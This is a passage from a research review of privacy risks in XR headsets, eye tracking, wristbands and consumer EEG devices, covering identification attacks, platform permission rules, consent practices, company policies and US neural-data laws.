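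Aziz and Komogortsev give the chance level as 2.6%, or one in 38, but they tested each model on only a quarter of the participants, nine or ten people at a time. If the model chose only among those people, as the pattern of scores suggests, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Smoothed gaze would then have revealed nothing measurable about identity, and 40.8% would be about four times chance instead of sixteen. The groups are also so small that the apparent rise for protected hands is probably noise.

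Even so, 40.8% may understate the risk. The program did worse with all three protected signals than with the protected hands alone, because it didn't learn to ignore the useless ones. A real attacker could try each combination and keep the best. When only gaze was left unprotected, the program scored 48.9% with all three signals, but an attacker who used gaze alone would get 62.5%. An attacker can therefore do at least as well as the least protected signal allows, so adding a sensor to a headset can undo protection that worked before. Altering the data also doesn't hide the user's movements from a camera in the room, which is all that the passcode attack by Heo and colleagues needs.

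### How far to trust published success rates

Most published defences have not been tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and adjusts to it. Of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested only an unaware attacker, 11 tested only an adaptive one, 5 tested both, and 8 reported neither test. An unaware attacker is a reasonable model for somebody who stumbles on altered data, but not for a company that studies its users' recordings for months. The identification rates in the 26 papers that tested only an unaware attacker are best read as the least an attacker could achieve. MetaGuard is an example of how large the gap between the two attackers' identification rates can be, but only the 5 papers that tested both let a reader measure it.

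The number of participants per study ranges from 4 to 56,082, with a median of 61, so identification rates from different papers are seldom comparable. Small studies also provide little data for training the attack program. The attack that defeated MetaGuard used an unusually large collection of recordings, and a platform company could collect far more. A defence that works against a program trained on a few dozen people may therefore fail against one trained on a platform company's data.

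Only three of the papers present methods that take effect before the sensors record anything, so nearly all the published rates hold only if the headset maker is honest. Outsiders also can't easily check many of these rates, because only 18 papers come with public code or data.

User studies are also scarce. Of the thirty defences that would affect people while they use the headset, only ten were tested on users. Researchers more often measure how much the altered movement differs from the original, assuming that a smaller difference means a better experience.

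Ibragimov and Ragan tested that assumption by showing 286 people Beat Saber replays altered by noise, smoothing or downsampling. The average displacement ranged from 1 to 11 centimetres and explained under 1% of the variation in how acceptable each person found the different replays. Participants' ratings of precision, timing, privacy risk and trust explained about 37%, though probably in part because people answer similar questions on one form in similar ways. Most participants were young computer science students, and they were judging somebody else's game, so the study can't show how masking feels to a player.

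The study shows that measuring distortion in centimetres is a poor substitute for asking users whether they find it acceptable. Trust predicted acceptance better than any other factor, but people cannot tell from watching a replay whether a program could identify the player. Users might therefore accept a defence that an adaptive attacker could easily defeat.

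## On-device processing and app permissions

A headset can often protect its wearer better by computing what an app needs and passing on only the result than by masking the data it sends. It can then delete the raw signal or keep it where apps can't reach it. A fitness game that counts squats, for example, needs only one number that goes up every few seconds. The head and hand movement data behind that count contains 1,620 numbers a second at 90 frames a second, and could identify the player.

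This approach limits what an app attacker or someone who later obtains the app's files can learn, but it doesn't stop a platform attacker.

### Responding to gaze without sharing it

When a Vision Pro wearer looks at a photograph in an app, the photograph lights up to show what a pinch would select. The headset's operating system, visionOS, draws this highlight itself, without telling the app where the wearer is looking. Apple's developer talk *Design hover interactions for visionOS* explains that the app supplies a normal and a highlighted version of each element in advance. The system switches between them outside the app's own process, so the app can't tell which one is showing.

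According to UploadVR, the app receives nothing until the wearer pinches, and then it receives only which item they were looking at. If the wearer opens the fourth of six photographs, the app receives that selection, but not how long they looked at the other five or in what order. If the choice took ten seconds, a tracker running at 90 samples a second would have recorded 900 gaze directions.

The design also restricts honest developers. A photo app can show the size of a download when the wearer looks at the button, but can't start the download until they pinch. Look to Scroll, which moves a page when the wearer looks near its edge, is a partial exception. An app that tracks its own scroll position could estimate how fast someone reads and where they stopped. Scrolling by hand reveals much the same information, so the added privacy risk is probably small.

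### What apps can get on each platform

Other makers let apps request the gaze data itself. The table compares the rules in Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) and Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026). It also draws on Meta's supplemental privacy policy for its VR products (2025) and the permissions in *ManifestPermission* for Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses.

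| Device and signal | What apps receive | Permission | What the company may receive or keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Pro, gaze | Selections only, with an exception for streaming | None for selections | No gaze data or setup measurements, according to Apple |
| Vision Pro, hands | Approximate size and shape of the hands, and their movement | Each app must ask | No setup measurements, according to Apple |
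| Quest Pro, gaze | Live gaze data, but no eye images or calibration | Each app must ask | Some gaze data, including in crash logs |
| Quest, head and controllers | Position and orientation | No opt-in in Meta's policy | Position, orientation and controller speed |
| Meta wristband | Recognised gestures | Not covered in Meta's notice | Sensor data sent with bug reports |
| Android XR, gaze | Position and direction of each eye, coarse or fine | Each app must ask | Not covered in Google's developer documents |
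| Android XR, head | Head tracking data | Each app must ask, except some OpenXR apps | Not covered in Google's developer documents |

Apple's rule on gaze is the strictest, but the company has loosened it since publishing that notice in December 2025. From visionOS 26.4, a computer in the wearer's home or in a data centre can draw a scene and stream it to the headset, sending full detail only where the wearer is looking. Apple's *Foveated Streaming* confirms that the computer uses the approximate region of the wearer's gaze to do this.

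Accounts differ on who can see that region. UploadVR reports that Apple's interface gives developers roughly where the wearer is looking. According to *Foveated Streaming Framework*, NVIDIA's streaming software uses the region only to set picture quality and doesn't pass it to the application. If NVIDIA is right, the game doesn't receive the wearer's gaze, but keeping it private now depends partly on software outside the headset.

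In visionOS 27.0, Apple opened this kind of streaming to other companies' software. An Apple engineer set out the conditions in *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Apple reviews each streaming extension before granting access, the extension runs separately from the game, and the wearer must give permission at the start of every session. The extension gets gaze data only as precise as streaming requires, and technical restrictions help keep the data inside it. The engineer doesn't explain how the remote computer then determines which part of the picture to sharpen.

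In another forum thread, *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, a developer asked Apple to go further and provide summaries such as how steady the wearer's gaze was or how long it stayed on one region. Apple refused, replying that eye data is restricted to the streaming protocol. The refusal seems wise, since those summaries resemble the features researchers use to infer workload and identity.

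On the Quest Pro, Meta deletes the eye images on the headset and gives permitted apps only the gaze data computed from them. It also withholds calibration data from apps. This should make it much harder for apps to identify people, since Lohr and colleagues identified people so well from the personal correction in their test.

Meta's headsets process eye images on the device, but Meta can still receive gaze and calibration data computed from them. It may process gaze data on its servers to animate the wearer's avatar in one of its own multiplayer apps, and crash logs may contain recent gaze data and calibration data. Meta keeps these logs until it no longer needs them to provide the service or the user deletes the account.

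Once a third-party app has gaze data, Meta's main control is its policy for developers. In an earlier paper on the Quest Pro, Meta warned that developers who broke that policy could lose access to the data and have their apps deactivated. But Meta acknowledges that it doesn't control how these apps use, store or share gaze data. Meta can penalize misuse only if somebody discovers it, and data is hard to trace once it reaches a developer's server.

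Head and controller movement gets less protection than gaze, although the evidence that it identifies people is stronger. Meta's supplemental policy makes eye tracking optional but lists headset position and controller speed simply as information it collects. The policy permits Meta to use information from its VR products for measurement, analytics and promotional services, including ads. That wording is broad enough to include movement data, though it doesn't show that Meta uses movement data this way. In a separate disclosure, Meta (2025) states that it decides case by case how long to keep Quest data. Users can download or delete their data.

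Android XR has a head-tracking permission, but apps don't need it if they run in one full-view mode built on OpenXR, a standard interface for XR software. Immersive games are likely to use such a mode, and the largest identification study used recordings from games.

Google's *Understand permissions for XR* describes separate permissions for coarse eye tracking, which is for uses such as avatars, and fine eye tracking, which is for selecting and controlling things by eye. Google's developer specification, *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025), doesn't give a numerical precision for either. Both types of tracking also report whether each eye is open or shut, so an app with only coarse access could count blinks, which GAZEploit used to detect when someone was typing.

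The fine eye-tracking permission also covers very different uses. According to Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering*, a guide for users of its game-building software, an Android XR app has to request fine eye tracking just to use foveated rendering. A game that tracks eyes only to draw faster would request the same permission as one that studies the player's attention. Google "strongly recommended" that apps get specific consent before they store or transfer eye data, which protects users less than a technical barrier would.

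Face tracking on Android XR is closer to Apple's approach. Apps that request access to the face cameras get only an "avatar video stream", according to Road to VR's *Google Confirms Android XR Allows Passthrough Camera Access*. How much this protects wearers depends on how closely the avatar copies them.

### Wristband commands and muscle signals

In ordinary use, the software on Meta's wristband combines muscle signals with motion data, identifies the wearer's gesture and sends the matching command to the glasses. Meta's *EMG accessories* also describes this processing as local. Outside developers can build apps that respond to the gestures, according to PPC Land, so an app might learn that the wearer pinched without receiving the muscle signals.

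When a wearer reports a bug, Meta may ask them to make gestures or write words by hand, then collect the sensor data and link it to their account. It may use this data to fix the fault and to develop its products, and keeps it until the wearer deletes the data or the account. Because Meta knows which words the wearer was trying to write, these samples are well suited to training a decoder.

The band's radio link may be a weak point. Goodtech's *Le bracelet neuronal de Meta piraté en open source* (2026) reports that Kinesis, an independent developer's tool, reads the band's raw stream because the band sends it over unencrypted Bluetooth. This claim rests on a single press report. Kinesis turns a pinch into a click, a rolling finger movement into a volume change and a flick of the wrist into a change of workspace. It could do all of that with commands the band had already decoded, so these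 functions don't show whether the stream contains muscle signals. If it does, an eavesdropper might be able to read handwriting from it.

### EEG headsets pass on the raw signal

Consumer EEG devices often have no comparable barrier. As Mandal and colleagues describe, Emotiv's Cortex interface supplies raw EEG to any app whose developer licence includes it. This licence is a check on the developer, but it doesn't require consent from the person being recorded, as a microphone prompt does. NeuroSky's ThinkGear sends raw samples to every program on the same computer that connects to it. A web page can also read a device through the browser after the user agrees once to pair it.

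A phone shows an indicator while an app is using the microphone, but not while one is reading EEG. Mandal and colleagues cite two audits of app stores for brain-computer interfaces that found no restriction on what an app could do with the EEG stream. VR add-ons can be just as open. PiEEG is crowdfunding a face cushion for headsets that streams EEG, blinks and facial muscle signals to other software, including the social app VRChat. Signals sent this way could bypass the headset's own permission for eye or face tracking, although the openness, which PiEEG presents as an advantage, is useful to researchers.

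Watching for large uploads wouldn't reliably expose a malicious app. The 14-channel Epoc X produces about 13 megabytes of data an hour, roughly a tenth as much as uncompressed speech audio. BrainPhone's programs are small enough to run on a phone, so an attacker could analyse the EEG there and send only a few digits. On-device processing protects the wearer only if the attacker doesn't control what leaves the device.

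### Proposals to restrict EEG access

In 2014, Tamara Bonaci and Howard Chizeck proposed the BCI Anonymizer, which would break the EEG signal into components on the user's device, extract the intended command and discard the rest. Apps would never receive or store the raw signal. A game controlled by imagined movement would get "left" or "right" instead of the EEG recording.

That would block attacks that need the full recording, including BrainPhone. It would be less effective against the flashing-image attacks, because an app that uses the P300 has to receive the item the user picked out. If a malicious app flashed bank logos instead of letters, the permitted command "the user selected item three" would itself reveal the private information. The Anonymizer would also have to check what the app was showing, or restrict which apps could use P300 commands.

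Mandal and colleagues propose four measures for operating systems and for drivers, the software that connects a headset to a computer. They have not tested any of these measures.

The main proposal is to give apps derived signals, such as a focus level, through a permission like the microphone's. Raw EEG would need a separate permission and a visible indicator. The prompt would describe what an app could infer, because people seldom realize what a sensor can reveal. This would keep raw samples from most apps and add little work for the headset or phone, which can easily compute the strength of a few frequency bands. Of the four measures, this one has the strongest case, even if BrainPhone's accuracy figures turn out to be too high.

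They would also suspend the stream, or greatly reduce its detail, during calls, whenever the microphone is on, and while the user enters a password. A gap of a few seconds would hardly affect an app that tracks slow changes in focus. But a phone can't detect when its owner is reading a card number aloud to someone in the room, or speaking on a call through a separate laptop. The phone would also have to suspend the stream for all of a long call unless it could predict when a secret was about to come up.

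The third measure is to add noise in the driver, enough to stop a program from classifying individual samples but not enough to obscure slow trends. BrainPhone combines samples by majority vote, which would counteract such noise. If the noise cut accuracy on single samples to 30% and the errors were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the right answer would get about 36 of the 119 votes for one spoken digit, and each wrong answer about nine. The vote would nearly always be correct if the errors were also independent. Real errors within an utterance are related, so the attack would do worse than that, but a defence still has to be tested on whole utterances. Mandal and colleagues suggest concentrating the noise on the left front electrodes, but they base this advice on the same flawed split of samples as their digit scores.

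Finally, any app that asked a user to speak or type particular content while EEG was streaming would have to use a system dialog that names the data it collects. This rule targets the trick BrainPhone uses during setup to get its training data. It would be difficult to enforce, because a game can display the words "say seven" without the operating system interpreting them. Mandal and colleagues accept that the rule wouldn't stop an app from inferring gender or identity.

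### Training and computing on data nobody else sees

Companies also want recordings to improve their products. Federated learning lets them train a model without collecting the recordings. The company sends the model to each device, which adjusts it using the wearer's data and sends back only the adjustments. The company then averages these into a new version. This hides the raw data from the company, but it uses battery power and network traffic, and it often makes the model less accurate because each person's data is different.

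The adjustments can also reveal data. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from them. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the company see only the total of all the devices' adjustments. If two headsets agree on a secret random number, say 40, one can add it to its adjustment of 3 and send 43, while the other subtracts it from its adjustment of 5 and sends −35. The company can add these to get 8 but can't recover the 3 or the 5. A real system uses many more devices, because with only two, each could work out the other's value from the total.

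Neither technique limits what the finished model can do. A company could use federated learning to train a model that accurately recognises people by their brain signals without collecting any recordings.

Encrypted computation protects data that has to leave the device. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on data it can't read and returns a result that only the user can decrypt. This commonly takes thousands of times more computing than the same calculation on readable data. It might suit an overnight sleep report, but is unlikely to suit a headset that must react to each eye movement within milliseconds.

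Secure multiparty computation instead splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. It requires much more communication between the computers, and the protection fails if enough of their operators collude. Mandal and colleagues cite *Protecting Privacy of Users in Brain-Computer Interface Applications* (Agarwal, Dowsley and colleagues, 2019), which used this method to estimate drivers' drowsiness from several users' EEG. An employer who received the drowsiness scores would still learn that a driver was tired, even though the brain signals stayed hidden.

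### What still gets through

The platform company decides what apps receive under all of these permission systems, and it can change those rules later. Apple added its exceptions for streaming in ordinary software updates. Meta's notice for the Quest Pro doesn't bind the company to the same rules for its upcoming VR Glasses, which will also track the eyes. Outsiders can check what an app receives more easily than what the operating system keeps or sends to its maker.

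Derived signals can also be as private as the raw ones. When someone writes a message with the wristband, the derived signal is the message. A focus score sent once a second gives an employer 28,800 readings in an eight-hour day, enough to show when a worker's attention drifted, if the score is accurate. Embeddings can identify people. The avatar in GAZEploit exposed typing even though Apple had kept the gaze data from apps. A platform therefore has to examine everything it computes from a sensor, including what it displays, not only the data it gives developers.

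Permissions can keep motion data from apps that don't need it, such as a calculator or a film player, but some games can't work without it. A sword-fighting game needs the position of the player's hands in every frame, and a multiplayer game has to send enough of that movement to other headsets to animate the player's avatar. For these games, the remaining technical option is to mask the movement.

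## Consent and company practice

Companies usually cite the user's consent to justify collecting a signal that a product can't work without. That consent is valid only if users have the relevant information, understand it, are free to refuse, and can change their minds later.

### Testing consent on a new headset

Someone who buys an EEG headband to help them concentrate and taps "I agree" to pair it with its app gives informed consent only if they know what the band records, where the recording goes, who can use it, how long it can be kept and what others could infer from it. Companies often leave out the last item. Bozkir and colleagues cite a review of policies for augmented reality (AR) headsets, which found that even device-specific policies, such as the Quest Pro's, covered eye images and gaze but not what someone could infer from them.

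Buyers also have to understand what they read. Most people who read a clear description of a headband's electrodes won't realize that a stored recording might identify them. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes an informal test of five consumer devices. The team had worked with data for over two decades, but still had to learn the jargon on the boxes and in the manuals.

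Whether users can refuse data collection depends on the product. A Quest Pro owner can decline eye tracking and keep playing, but an EEG headband can't work without EEG. Requiring consent to EEG collection is therefore fair. It is less fair to make the same consent cover data sharing or AI training, which a focus score doesn't need. The Open Knowledge Foundation found this kind of bundling on all five devices it examined, and one maker reserved the right to share data with insurers or the police. The foundation doesn't name the devices, so readers can't check its account against the terms.

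The fourth condition is that people can withdraw consent. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024), in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, reviewed 30 companies for the Neurorights Foundation, which supports more regulation of neural data. They note that the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. One company, Neeuro, told customers who wanted to withdraw to stop using its products and write to the company, which is much harder than tapping a button. Withdrawal also can't retrieve copies that other companies already hold, or easily undo a model's training on the data.

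Researchers usually handle consent better than companies do. Before participants in the BrainPhone study signed anything, Mandal and colleagues explained the headset, the data, the purpose of the study and the privacy risks under investigation. Participants could withdraw at any time. Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* points out that academic studies also have to pass an ethics review, while many commercial EEG devices come with little more than an "I agree" button. Companies can't explain the risks to every customer in person, but they could describe the same risks on one screen.

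### Inferences nobody can describe yet

Even a careful explanation covers only the risks people know about at the time. If the headband company stores the raw EEG, someone could train a model five years later that predicts dementia from it. The company would have hidden nothing, because nobody knew the prediction was possible, but the buyer would have agreed only to the use of their EEG for a focus score.

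*Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology* warns that patients, too, may not foresee what others could infer about their current or future mental states. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review of the ethics literature, lists inadequate consent to future uses as one of four main concerns about brain data.

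A company could ask at the start for broad consent to "research and product improvement", but the buyer would then be trusting the company's future judgement rather than agreeing to a particular use. Asking again before each new use respects the buyer's choice better. However, the company would have to keep recordings linked to contact details, which is itself a privacy risk, and exclude the data of anyone who didn't reply.

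Deleting the raw signal once the software has computed the score prevents later inferences from it, including useful ones. This seems the best default for a focus tracker, since the product rarely needs old samples and anyone who wants to contribute to research could opt in. Some proposals go further and would limit certain uses even with the user's consent.

### What 30 companies' policies allow

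Genser and colleagues looked for companies that sell neural recording devices directly to consumers, then read every policy that covered the devices. Two researchers coded each document separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. Eight companies had published policies only for their websites, so buyers could not find out before paying how those companies would handle their neural recordings.

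| What the company may do or offer | Policy allows or implies it | Policy rules it out | Unclear or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share personal data with third parties | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Sell data | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Let users withdraw consent | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Let users delete data | 14 | 0 | 16 |

The review reports that 29 of the 30 companies can share data with third parties, but only 20 reserved the right to do so, most often with service providers. The other nine had unclear policies, which the review counted as permission. There is some justification for this in the United States, where the main federal consumer protection law doesn't require companies to post a privacy policy or delete data on request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). A company that never promised to keep data private therefore doesn't break a promise by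 sharing it. The claim that over 85% can sell data has even less support, because it rests on two policies that imply sales and 24 that don't mention them.

Only 13 companies mentioned neural data in their policies, and several of those listed it separately from personal information. A promise to delete "personal information" may therefore not cover EEG data. Emotiv's policy allowed it to keep customers' EEG data after they closed their accounts, stored under a code instead of a name, on the grounds that it was no longer personal information. That is doubtful, because some programs are good at recognising people by their EEG. In a separate case in 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv over a user's brain data. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* analyses that decision.

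Company practices varied widely. The FocusCalm headband's app kept EEG data on the phone and deleted it after each use, according to its policy. Muse, which makes a meditation headband, could keep an inactive customer's personal information for up to ten years. Twelve companies let users withdraw consent and have their data deleted, though some offered these rights only where the law required them, such as in the EU or California.

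Genser and colleagues read policies but did not observe data flows, so their review cannot show whether companies share less data than their policies allow or break those policies. They contacted each company up to three times for its documents, and only 11 replied. The review also covers far fewer companies than the Centre for Future Generations now counts in the consumer market, and many of the policies may have changed since 2024.

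Minielly and colleagues interviewed senior people at companies that make brain-sensing wearables, according to *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* (Huang, Paul and colleagues, 2024). Some interviewees described strict controls and said they didn't sell data. Others said a company had to own the data to make money from it, and one said most companies deliberately avoid having privacy policies so as not to draw attention to the issue.

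### What XR apps send and what they disclose

Researchers have checked XR apps more directly by comparing their privacy policies with their code or network traffic. *OVRseen (2021)*, the first such audit, covered popular apps on Meta's Quest 2 and counted data flows, each defined by an app, a type of data and a destination. The apps' policies did not properly disclose about 70% of the flows, and 69% of all flows served purposes unrelated to the app's core functions.

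Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem*, surveyed 6,565 apps in five stores and found that 21.5% had no valid privacy policy. They also examined the code of 802 free apps for functions that read body, face, eye or hand data. The code didn't match the policy in 17.5% of the apps from Meta's store and 18.3% of those from Pico's. Code that can read this data doesn't prove that the app sent it anywhere. The figures are approximate because the software that read the policies made mistakes on three of the 20 that the researchers checked by hand.

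The newest audit, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), covers the Vision Pro. Apple gives outsiders no way to automate the headset, so the researchers built a device that connects to it as a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. The device explored each of 324 apps for up to 20 minutes while the researchers captured the traffic. They compared it with each app's privacy policy, its App Store privacy label and a disclosure file that developers submit to Apple.

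Of the 247 apps that sent data, 188 had at least one violation, and 61.1% of the privacy-related flows lacked proper disclosure. Sixty-four apps sent a type of data that was listed on their labels as not collected. Most of the undisclosed data went to outside services, such as analytics companies whose code developers had built into their apps. Developers may not know what that code collects, in which case they can't tell users.

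Apple reproduced the findings. Xiong and colleagues also found contact details for 119 developers, but only ten replied. Two agreed to improve their disclosures, while others argued that their labels already covered the data or disputed how the researchers had classified it. In the main accuracy test, which used a separate set of apps, the system found 151 of 157 violations that a person had found by hand. The test shows that the system explores apps thoroughly, but it doesn't settle the disputes about whether its classifications are right, because both searches used the same rules for deciding what counted as a violation.

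The undisclosed data was mostly device details, identifiers and usage records, not gaze or hand movement. This is unsurprising for gaze, because Apple withholds it from most apps. Although the audit is good evidence that reading the label isn't enough to give informed consent, it provides little evidence that Vision Pro apps leak body data.

### What users find acceptable

Bozkir and colleagues tested which details of an AR product make people uneasy. After exclusions, their sample included 504 people in the United States (average age 44) and 511 in Germany (average age 30). Each person rated how comfortable they would be if an assistant app could infer 11 things about them, such as stress or a heart condition, first on one device (AR glasses or a smartphone) and then on the other. The researchers randomly varied who received the data, how long they kept it, and whether the app used it in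 a helpful or unhelpful way.

How an inference was used had the most consistent effect. People were more comfortable with helpful uses for all 11 inferences. However, some descriptions changed the recipient as well as the use. For a heart condition, the app suggested seeing a doctor in the helpful version and told the wearer's insurer and employer in the unhelpful one. Part of the effect may therefore be that people disliked those recipients.

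People were also less comfortable when friends, colleagues, company staff or the public could see the data than when it stayed on the device. But they mostly rated storage in the app's cloud no worse than storage on the device. It is risky to treat cloud storage as separate from access by other people, because a recording in the cloud can later reach staff, business partners or a company's new owner. Keeping data for a month rather than a day made no clear difference, but keeping it indefinitely caused more discomfort for five of the 11 inferences.

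The researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether the device was glasses or a phone, though most participants had never owned AR glasses. Germans were more concerned than Americans about eight of the inferences, but for two of these, activity and stress, the difference disappeared in a simpler analysis. The US sample, unlike the German one, matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, so some of the remaining difference may come from who took part.

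Earlier studies found people fairly relaxed about eye tracking. Bozkir and colleagues suspect those people didn't know what it could reveal. This is plausible, but their survey can't confirm it, because every question named something that could be inferred from eye-tracking data, and no comparison group answered without that information.

Less is known about attitudes to brain data. Huang and colleagues asked 1,450 Americans to rate the sensitivity of 33 kinds of information. People may consider some brain data less sensitive than a social security number but more sensitive than their taste in media. The survey dates from December 2017, before most current products existed. It measured how sensitive the data seemed to people rather than whether they understood what the data could reveal.

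### Pressure at work and school

When an employer asks a worker to wear a headband, the worker may fully understand the policy and still not be free to refuse. According to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, trucking and mining companies use SmartCap headbands to monitor alertness. A Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home or taken them off critical posts after warnings from sensors in their hats.

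LAist gives no accuracy figures for either system. EEG is a fair guide to drowsiness, so the idea is plausible, but the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the consequences. A truck driver who takes an unnecessary break loses half an hour, while a missed warning could kill someone. If the employer docks pay or keeps a record for appraisals, a worker who was awake is punished for a false alarm.

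Other projects lack this safety justification. LAist reports that, according to Emotiv, SAP used Emotiv's technology to personalise training, Dell used it to plan employees' breaks, and the property company JLL used it to study whether office layouts affect performance. Emotiv described all three as experiments and opposes covert or coercive surveillance with neural data. Employees' ability to decline without consequences matters more than a signed form.

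Some workers may not even be given a consent form. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, employers can monitor staff without their knowledge. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026) generally bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data.

Children have less power to refuse than employees do. Genser and colleagues describe a primary school in Jindong District, China, that received 50 headbands from an investor in BrainCo, the company behind FocusCalm. The school reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration. The full data went to the teacher and the company's server, but not to the parents. BrainCo replied that the product was for training concentration, not monitoring it.

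The school suspended the programme after a *Wall Street Journal* video about it drew more than a million views in 2019. It was responding to public anger rather than to evidence about the scores' accuracy. Accounts of the case don't show how well the scores matched the children's attention, and a child thinking hard about something other than the lesson might have scored well.

### The case for letting people agree

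People should still be able to share their data. Someone who can't speak may gladly give up some privacy for an implant that restores speech. *Mental privacy* reports accuracy of up to 97.5% in decoding attempted speech from people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Someone with such an implant may also want researchers to keep the recordings to improve the device for future patients. A rule that overrode these choices would deny people something they want.

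Healthy users can have good reasons too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril* notes that patients often find it hard to sleep in a clinic, so a headband at home may record their sleep better. Widely used wearables could also supply the large datasets that medical researchers lack. Huang and colleagues cite Jwa and colleagues, who argue that with proper safeguards, the benefits of sharing brain data on a large scale outweigh the risks.

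These arguments support a separate, voluntary choice over bundled consent. Muse and Emotiv both had voluntary research programmes at the time of the 2024 review, so offering this choice is practical. However, Muse's programme covered both research and product improvement, and a customer might support only one of them.

One person's consent also can't address harm to other people. The Brain2Qwerty results suggest that people who share their brain recordings may help a company read the signals of someone who refused to share theirs.

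## United States law on neural and biometric data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules for a headset or headband company depend mostly on where its customers live. Six states have passed laws that name neural data. Elsewhere, laws on biometric or health data cover some of the same signals, but in many states a company that records its customers' brain activity has to follow little more than its own privacy policy.

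### Federal law

HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle records for them. It protects an EEG that a neurologist orders but not one that somebody records at home with a meditation headband, because the headband company isn't a health care provider.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any consumer business, but it does so one company at a time. In 2021 it accused Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, of sharing health data with marketing and analytics firms after promising to keep it private. The same year it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. That order is the more useful precedent for brain data because it covered the trained models as well as the photos.

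In a 2023 policy statement, the FTC counted characteristic movements, such as a person's gait, as biometric information, which might help the agency in a case about VR recordings. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general powers.

Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC in April 2025 to look into neurotechnology companies, and that September they introduced the MIND Act (S.2925). The bill would have the FTC study how companies use neural data and related signals, such as eye tracking and voice, and recommend rules to Congress. Most state neural-data laws leave out these related signals. The bill would not itself restrict headset makers, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

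Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could reduce protection. It would override state privacy laws so broadly that states could no longer strengthen them as technology changes, according to *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the bill.

### The state neural-data laws

Colorado passed the first neural-data law in April 2024, and California, Montana and Connecticut had followed by June 2025. Support was close to unanimous. No chamber in the four states recorded more than 15 votes against, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026).

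Legislators agreed much less on how to define neural data. Victory (2025) compares the four definitions in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* and finds that each covers different data. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that the bills introduced in 2026 had no uniform definition either.

Delaware's governor signed a fifth law of this kind, HB 380, on September 2, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes its terms, and the table compares it with the first four laws.

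| State and start date | Data covered | Nervous system | Inferences from other signals | Permission needed | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Neural data used, or meant to be used, for identification | Central and peripheral | Not mentioned in the definition | Consent | Attorney General and district attorneys |
| California, January 2025 | Neural data | Central and peripheral | Excluded | None, but consumers can opt out of sale and limit some uses | Attorney General and state privacy agency |
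| Montana, October 2025 | "Neurotechnology data" held by certain companies | Central and peripheral | Physical effects such as pupil dilation excluded | Express consent | Attorney General |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Neural data | Central only | Not mentioned in the definition | Consent | Attorney General |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data | Central; peripheral doubtful | Sensitive if they reveal a listed trait | Consent | Attorney General |

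Vermont also passed a law in 2026, which Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counts as the fifth, ahead of Delaware's. A bill before its legislature that March, H.814, covered brain-computer interfaces in health-related settings. It would have banned using one to bypass a person's conscious decision-making without specific written consent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). Such a law would do little to protect someone who wears focus headphones at a desk. Bills often change before the final vote, so the March version is weak evidence of what Vermont now requires.

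Morrison Foerster also describes bills in Virginia, Alabama, New York and Illinois. The bills range from a standalone neural-data law to rules for data brokers. Pluribus News's count a few months later included none of those states.

### What each definition leaves out

Colorado protects neural data as part of a wider category called biological data, which covers almost any measurement of the body, but only if it is "used or intended to be used" for identification. A company would need consent to log people in by their brainwaves, but under this provision it would not need consent to record the same EEG for a focus score, even if the recording could identify the wearer.

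Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products, if any, since companies don't typically use neural data to identify people. Programs such as NeuroShield show that companies could do so. Coverage depends on a company's purpose rather than on whether the data could identify someone, so a headband maker could sell recordings that it had never used to identify anyone. It would not have to ask wearers first, though they could opt out of the sale, as they can for any personal data in Colorado.

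The narrower reading fits the words of Colorado's law better, because the identification limit is part of the definition of biological data. However, the law names neural data as a type of biological data, so the Attorney General could argue that legislators meant to protect all neural data. The bill's sponsor, Cathy Kipp, was worried about what companies might one day read from stored recordings, which supports that argument.

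California law defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and excludes anything inferred from nonneural information. A focus score computed from EEG therefore probably qualifies, while an identical score computed from pupil size probably doesn't.

California law gives neural data only limited protection beyond what it gives other personal information. A company doesn't need consent to collect it. Consumers can see, correct and delete their neural data and opt out of its sale, but they have those rights over all personal information. The main extra protection for sensitive data, which includes neural data, is the right to limit how a business uses it, according to a California Legislature analysis of a later bill.

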